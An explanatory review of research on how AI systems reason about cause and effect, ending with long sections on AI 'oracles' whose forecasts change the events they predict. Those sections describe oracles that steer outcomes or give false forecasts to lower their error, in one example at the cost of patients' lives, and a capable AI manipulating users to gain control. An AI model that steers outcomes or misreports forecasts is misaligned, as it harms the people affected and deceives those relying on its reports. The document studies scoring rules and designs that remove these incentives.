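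They also make the less obvious claim that a passively trained system can learn how to experiment. In their simplest test, five variables influence one another in a pattern that changes every round. An expert program sets each variable in turn, records how the others respond, and uses the results to push one variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate recordings of this expert, leaving out every pattern in which variable D affected variable E.

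The network then acted for itself in patterns where D was the main influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simple rules based on correlations did. It could not have learned from the recordings that D affects E, but it had learned how to find out by intervening. A follow-up test showed that observation alone was not enough.

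The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on written puzzles in which it had to change objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Chinchilla first saw four worked examples, which covered only two of the three properties. It could then solve puzzles about the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

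These were small, artificial problems, and the training recordings contained many well-designed experiments. The result applies to systems that can experiment before they decide. A language model answering the court administrator can't phone a random half of the defendants and wait for their hearings, though it could suggest that the court do so.

### Treating an action as evidence

A model trained on records of experts can make a related mistake when it starts to act on its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

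In the recordings, the opened box always contains the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly predict a prize. Now the model has to choose a box, and since the expert opened each one half the time, it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½.

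Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so it isn't evidence of the prize's location.

The mistake can persist even when results come in. In another of their examples, a player chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the recordings knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know starts with a probability of 20% for each machine. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to

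(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 8%.

If the model also counts its own choice as though an expert had made it, the probability rises instead:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

In one simulated run, a model with this fault played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the fault. In three runs without it, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

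A language model predicts its next sentences partly from the ones it has already written. In caseworkers' notes, a recommendation to investigate is a sign that the worker saw something worrying. If a language model writes the recommendation itself and then assesses the danger to the child, it may overestimate that danger, because such recommendations in its training data usually followed something worrying that a caseworker had seen.

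The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns only from their results. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts and then learns what an expert would have done. This requires a live expert, and the researchers describe achieving the same from recordings alone as an open problem. The fault disappears if the model can see everything the expert knew, and it matters little if the conversation contains most of it.

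Lampinen and colleagues' evidence consists of mathematics and toy simulations, and doesn't show how often the fault affects language models in use. Many of those models have been trained further on their own responses, and the researchers expect this to make the models' causal strategies more robust.

### Recalling, predicting and noticing

If the court administrator asks what effect text messages had in New York, a language model only has to recall a published result. If she asks what effect they would have in a county that has never tried them, it has to make a prediction. If she quotes the Jefferson County figures and asks for help with a proposal to hire more callers, it has to point out that the proposal depends on an effect the figures don't establish. A language model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

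A language model that recalls a result can easily seem to have predicted it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call it parametric leakage when a test's answers were already in the model's training data. For example, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had language models predict the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature. A model trained on those articles could do well without being able to predict the results of new experiments.

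### Predicting the results of new experiments

The best evidence on experiments with people comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the material, and used the difference between the simulated responses as the predicted effect.

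The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. They remained accurate for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain their accuracy. The 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

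Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages changed opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the language model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. A charity could still use its predictions to choose among messages, but they could badly mislead a charity deciding whether any message was worth the cost.

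Survey experiments are also a favourable case, since they typically measure how people respond to something they have just read. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large studies that test many interventions at once), though they were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. These results don't show whether a language model can predict how a year of home visits would affect a family.

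Machine learning offers a different test, because researchers can run new experiments quickly and language models already propose them. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They asked for improvements half the time and otherwise for plausible changes that would make the program worse. Five language models then predicted the score after each change, and the researchers analysed 269 of the changes.

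| Language model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction correct | Average predicted change per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. The researchers estimate that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. The predictions are therefore useful for deciding what to try first, but some were far off. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in the dog-breed program and predicted that it would do harm. Opus 5.5 also predicted a substantial drop in the score, but the score rose substantially.

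Bansal and colleagues conclude from the last column that all five language models underestimate large changes. That is true on average for changes that turned out to be large, but someone deciding whether to try an idea has to estimate the result from the prediction. Dividing R² by the figure in the last column gives the average result per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Kimi K3. By this measure, the predictions are somewhat too large, as they were in the social science experiments.

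The outcomes were new, but the tasks were old public competitions that the language models' training data may have covered extensively. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on the task of detecting abusive comments and 0.39 on the dog breed task, and for GPT-6 Astra it ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. An organisation with a new kind of problem would not know in advance how accurate either model would be.

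### When the setting changes

Even a sound experiment measures an effect only under particular conditions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how well a language model can use experimental results from one setting to predict results in another. They drew on 2,653 experiments in nine research environments, each with its own starting model, data and training method. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much a proposed change would help when given no earlier results, results from the same environment, or results only from other environments.

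They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the changes with the actual order. Across five familiar environments, the correlation averaged 0.77 when predictions used results from the same environment and 0.51 when they used no results. Across five unfamiliar environments, it averaged 0.73 when predictions used results from other environments and 0.63 when they used none.

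The averages of 0.77 and 0.73 have only one environment in common, which trains a small language model called OLMo3-100M, so the drop between them may not be as small as it looks.

| Rank correlation for OLMo3-100M | Results from the same environment | Results only from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies results of similar changes) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
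| Ridge regression (a simple linear model) | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The language model's score fell by 0.07, while the simpler methods' scores fell by 0.22 and 0.41. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different sets of changes. Without any earlier results, Opus 5 scored 0.62 on the first set and 0.69 on the second, so the second was probably easier and the true drop somewhat larger. Relative to those scores, results from elsewhere improved its ranking by 0.14, half the 0.28 improvement from results in the same environment.

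Results from other environments can mislead when the starting point differs. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Changes involving Muon had helped in most environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted a decline of 0.035 without any earlier results, apparently because it could take Nanochat's existing setup into account. Likewise, a court that already sends reminders would gain less from a new reminder programme than the published trials suggest.

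All five unfamiliar environments trained small language models on text, and one of the sources for OLMo3-100M was a larger version of the same model, so the environments were only mildly unfamiliar. Moving a programme from one country's welfare system to another's is a much bigger change, and accuracy could fall much further.

Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models on OLMo3-100M. The weakest model given earlier results (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest model given none (0.62). If the same holds elsewhere, an agency would gain more from giving its language model the results of relevant trials than from buying a better one.

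### Noticing that a question is about an effect

GPT-6 Astra predicted the direction of most changes to machine-learning programs, but in Zhang and Coston's experiment it never wrote correct code for the unguided child-welfare request. The ability to predict effects is evidently not enough for a language model to recognise that a request depends on one.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied how a question's framing affects what he calls causal caution, or refusing to infer an effect from inadequate evidence. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that didn't establish an effect. Each scenario had an academic version, which gave the data and asked for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and a practical version, which asked for help with a management decision.

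In one scenario, companies that invested more in AI had cut more jobs. The academic question was whether AI had caused the cuts. In the practical version, a company wanted to propose using AI to reduce its workforce and asked how to structure the argument.

In the first stage, four language models answered each version of each scenario ten times, giving 480 responses. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a third factor influencing both AI adoption and the result. In the second stage, he asked the practical questions again in new conversations, and after each answer he asked the model to reconsider it from the perspective of causal relationships.

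| Cautious responses | Academic question | Practical question | Practical question, second stage | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 18% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 7% | 73% |

Okumura's explanation is that these language models have learned to be helpful, and that a request for practical advice makes them less likely to express doubts they are able to express. In the second stage, 207 of the 240 first answers lacked caution, and 186 of those became cautious after a single sentence that mentioned no specific flaw. This recovery supports part of the explanation, since it shows that the models clearly could identify the problems.

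The fall is harder to interpret, because five of the six practical questions left out the data. For example, one was about how to present AI to the board and included no figures, so there was no correlation for the language model to question. The sixth repeated the finding that reports took 40% less time to write after a consulting firm adopted AI. Of the 40 responses to that question, 34 were cautious, compared with 1 of the 200 responses to the other five.

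Okumura attributes the exception to its wording, since it asked "How should we judge this?" while the others assumed a course of action. It differed in both respects, so the experiment can't separate their effects. He deliberately left the data out because he thought repeating it would change the information as well as the framing, but leaving it out also changes the information. The academic questions also explicitly mentioned causal relationships, so the comparison partly measures the effect of a hint.

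The study therefore provides good evidence that language models often fail to raise causal problems unprompted, and weak evidence that a practical framing is the reason. All the questions were in Japanese and concerned business, so it is unclear whether advice on public policy would show the same pattern. Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores that Opus 4.7 gave its own practical answers and agreed with 90% of them.

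Okumura's request to reconsider has a practical advantage over the detailed instructions that Zhang and Coston recommend for risk models. The same sentence works for any topic, so a company could add it automatically, without anyone having to spot the problem first. Okumura also suggests giving the causal check to a separate AI agent that had no part in writing the proposal, though he hasn't tested this.

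However, every scenario in his study called for doubt, so a language model that listed possible flaws in any evidence would have scored perfectly. A useful check would require the model to question the Jefferson County phone calls but accept that the New York trial had measured a real effect.

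## AI predictors whose answers affect the outcome

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI safer by building it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. An oracle can still change events because people act on its answers. If more than one answer would prove accurate once people acted on it, rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't determine which one it gives.

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle what share of a group of comatose patients will recover. If the answer is 10%, doctors and families withdraw life support from most of them, and 10% recover. If the answer is 50%, treatment continues and 50% recover. Both answers are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors differ:

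- for 10%, 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- for 50%, 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25.

An oracle that minimised its expected error would answer 10%, and 40 fewer patients in every hundred would recover. Its error would be lower only because the outcome would be closer to certain, as with the lender that steered borrowers towards default. If an answer of 90% also came true, its squared error would be 0.09 as well, so losing most of the patients would score the same as saving most of them.

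Training on old records doesn't directly reward a model for steering outcomes, because new answers can't change old outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways steering could arise anyway. A model might search through possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour the models that prove most accurate in use. A model trained only on history might also keep optimising for accuracy after deployment, when its answers can affect the result.

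### When the best-scoring answer is wrong

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is proper if a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. Negative squared error, for example, is strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what such rules reward when the forecast does influence the event.

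Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after the oracle announces p. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p. Suppose that on another ward f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the recovery rate by 2.5 points. The only correct forecast is 30%, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. The error is lowest, at 0.205, when the oracle announces 20%, but then 27.5% of patients recover. The best-scoring forecast therefore misinforms the doctors and lowers the recovery rate.

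The same problem arises with other numbers. Let f(p) be the probability of the outcome when the forecast is p. At a correct forecast, the expected squared error changes at the rate f′(p) · (1 − 2p) as p rises. This rate is zero only if p is exactly 50% or slight changes to the forecast don't affect the outcome's probability. For any other correct forecast between 0 and 100%, a nearby wrong answer scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with just one correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if f is picked at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring answer is almost never a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 100%.

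When an AI's forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score better than an accurate one. In one hypothetical example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecasts of bank runs, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Under the assumed formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. But the AI gets the lowest expected squared error by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability 94.6%.

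The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With squared error and two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring answer and the truth is at most half the steepest slope of f, or 12.5 percentage points on the second ward. A different proper scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designer likes if the slope has a known limit. But such rules reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

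These rules still favour either the highest or the lowest correct forecast. To get the 50% forecast rather than the 10% one in the hospital example, the designer would have to know in advance which was better for patients. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only within his model of how yes-or-no forecasts affect events.

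Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, get around the limit by scoring a forecast against several outcomes instead of one. Expected squared error has two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p) · (1 − f(p)).

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is right. Steering pays because it reduces the second part, so they remove it. If a share s of n patients recovers after a forecast of p, the penalty is

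(s − p)² − s · (1 − s)/(n − 1),

which on average equals the first part alone. They prove that this method rewards correct forecasts wherever one exists. On the second ward, an answer of 20% now has an expected penalty of about 0.006, and 30% has none.

The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, so it can't score a forecast of a single election or war. It also gives the hospital's answers of 10% and 50% the same expected penalty of zero. Retraining an oracle on the results of its latest answers has a similar limitation, because the answers it settles on depend on its starting point. An oracle can be honest in either case, but someone still has to choose which forecast to give, because it affects whether patients live.

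### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. They wanted the design to work even for an extremely capable AI that might otherwise manipulate its users into giving it more control. The procedure has four steps.

1. The users ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
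2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it. This happens rarely, and they call it an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it. Its best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of the measured quantity F in that case. There is exactly one such value, even if no public forecast would come true or several would. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the causes of the reward and also finds that the incentive for self-fulfilling answers disappears.

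The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If 35% of the comatose patients would recover without a forecast, its prediction is 35%, regardless of how many recover once doctors read it. In the notation of earlier sections, this is the potential outcome without the intervention, where the intervention is publishing the answer. The erased cases resemble the random holdout group proposed for the Scottish admissions score.

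Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

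A warning should predict what would happen if nobody acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, a city planning an evacuation needs to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody moved. But an investor who wants to know next month's share price after everybody has read the forecast needs a prediction that accounts for the forecast's own effect on the price.

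Even for the hospital, the oracle's 35% does not estimate how many patients would recover if treatment continued for all of them, because the design removes the influence of the oracle's answer but not the influence of the doctors' own predictions.

Users also have to follow strict rules when an answer is erased. If they ask whether a drug works and the answer is hidden, they must still test the drug, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the answer against. They must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting an outcome influenced by the second one's answer. Hospitals that each ran their own oracle and hid answers at different times would create this problem unintentionally. Rare erasures also produce few scored cases. If one answer in a hundred were hidden, a hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a year would get about ten. *Counterfactual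 Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model, which avoids wasting real answers but makes the result depend on that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes a manipulative message much less likely. But people always read the answer, so if the oracle has to name next week's best-performing stock, its answer could still come true by leading people to buy that stock.

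### A predictor with no stake in the result

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose letting people read an AI predictor's answers but keeping the effects of those answers out of its training. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, released their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July 2026. The motive, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that AI trained to imitate people and achieve outcomes may develop goals its designers never intended.

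1. Developers rewrite their data so that most text becomes a record that somebody said something. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts.
2. They train a Predictor on this fixed dataset to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability of each statement given the data and some initial assumptions.
3. They train it to treat its own published answers as interventions.
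4. They ensure that no part of training, including the choice of which version to keep, rewards or penalises the Predictor for the consequences of publishing its answers.
5. Separate software decides what to publish, using written rules that people can audit.

The third step applies the remedy for the two-boxes mistake in the previous section. Publishing an answer should change the Predictor's estimates of what will happen to the patients, but not its estimates of how ill they already are.

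The fourth step removes the reward for answering 10%. The Predictor may learn that this answer would lead to fewer recoveries. Training can penalise it for getting that effect wrong, but not for causing it. If the hospital later records what happened, developers are allowed to add those records to the data for a new training run, but not to use them to adjust or select the Predictor in the current run.

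To learn how its answers affect outcomes, the Predictor needs overlap, meaning records in which similar patients received different forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. It is unclear how much such small situations would teach the Predictor about families deciding whether to withdraw life support.

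Somebody must also choose which number to publish. Ideally, the software publishes a number q that satisfies

q = Q(recovery | do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the hospital, both 10% and 50% qualify. The software could have a rule to prefer the number with less predicted harm, which is 50%. If no number qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest. The choice between good and bad self-fulfilling forecasts is still there, but people make it openly through the rules they write.

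The software can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. With no forecast, 65% of the patients fail to recover. After a forecast of 10%, 90% fail to recover, an increase of about 1.6 in the log odds. A limit of 1 would block that forecast but allow one of 50%, which lowers the risk.

### How strong is the safety theorem?

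A badly trained Predictor might underestimate harm so consistently that this check fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

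The proof takes a few lines once C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. The paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice. It argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

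The tiny number comes from assuming independence, which the theorem doesn't require and which is implausible here. A Predictor with one mistaken belief about emotional manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The paper concedes in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training objective. The argument that C is small is more persuasive, since training doesn't directly select for harmful errors, though it could still favour them by accident.

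The safety case also assumes that even an ideal Predictor's published answers would add little harm overall, and that withholding an answer is a safe default. The second assumption could fail in a hospital that needs an urgent answer. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several Predictors. The paper offers a design and a conditional theorem. It specifies what rewriting the data should achieve but gives no finished method for doing so, and it leaves empirical testing to future work, so it provides no evidence yet that a working system would meet the theorem's conditions.

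### Forecasts of the form "if we do A"

An oracle could instead forecast what would happen under each available decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. No single forecast can then be right, as in the earlier debt counselling example. But the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do.

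Exactly one correct set of forecasts exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision A and nothing else influences both A and the outcome. For an analyst who knows only which variables influence which, no weaker condition can guarantee that a correct set exists.

The condition fails when the choice of A reveals information. Suppose 50 of 100 comatose patients show a reflex that doctors can see but the oracle's data omits. With continued treatment, 60% of these patients would recover, compared with 20% of the others. Doctors continue treatment for 40 patients with the reflex and 10 without it, so 26 of the 50 treated patients recover. The oracle can truthfully report that 52% of patients recover when treatment continues. But if the hospital takes this as the effect of treatment and continues it for everyone, only 40% will recover.

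Doctors' response to the forecast can even make it wrong. If they respond by treating 30 of the patients without the reflex instead of 10, then 30 of 70 treated patients recover, or 43%. To predict the effect of a decision, the oracle must estimate P(Y | do(A)), which requires ignorability or an experiment. Neither the oracle nor its reader can tell from the words "if we do A" whether to use P(Y | A) or P(Y | do(A)).

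Scoring an oracle on its accuracy can also reward false forecasts, even with no hidden information. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and the hospital chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital chooses the better treatment, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle instead forecasts only 20% for the better treatment, the hospital chooses the other one, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The hospital doesn't discover the false forecast because no patient receives the better treatment.

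Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of misreporting in general. One solution is to reward the oracle according to how much the hospital values the result, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the loss from a worse treatment. They prove that this works if the hospital chooses the treatment with the best forecast and the treatments differ in value by at least a known amount. This method also requires the hospital to put a value on every result. The hospital could instead choose treatments partly at random so that every forecast might be tested, but it would then sometimes choose a treatment that looks worse.

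Hudson proposes making two or more oracles compete. With two, each oracle's reward is its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the hospital towards a predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither oracle gains. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one oracle forecasts 20% for the better treatment and the other gives the accurate forecast of 50%, the hospital chooses that treatment, and the first oracle's error is 0.34 against the other's 0.25. If both give inaccurate forecasts, either can gain by switching to the accurate one.

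Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the hospital chooses its preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this without favouring particular outcomes. Both proofs assume that every oracle knows the true probability of each result after each action. The proofs don't help with the hidden reflex, because two honest, competing oracles could both report 52%.

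The actions also need to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy different restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy a restaurant might lead him to order something cheap there, so the forecast still affects the outcome after he has chosen where to eat. Including the dish in the question removes that influence. Hudson also shows that users can search a very long list of detailed actions efficiently.

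### Tests in artificial worlds

Hudson tested competition in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately let training reward forecasts for their effect on the simulated user's choice. Without competition, models became very accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate across all eight, and the user's benefit soon stopped rising. With competition, accuracy across all eight actions and the user's benefit both kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned to influence the user's choice. The version that compared two different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster than training that ignored the effect of forecasts on choices.

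Boeken and colleagues tried their penalty on synthetic data, and Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to measure how far the best-scoring forecasts were from the truth. In all of these tests, the researchers chose how forecasts would affect events. The tests show that the incentives and some of the remedies work as the theory predicts, but they don't show whether today's language models tend to give forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

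*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way to test whether a model is using its predictions to steer what people do. Researchers would ask the model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, once after telling it that they will try to do whatever it says and once after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model named simpler experiments in the first case, that would be a sign of steering, but not a conclusive one, because a model might also name a simple experiment to give people instructions they could carry out.
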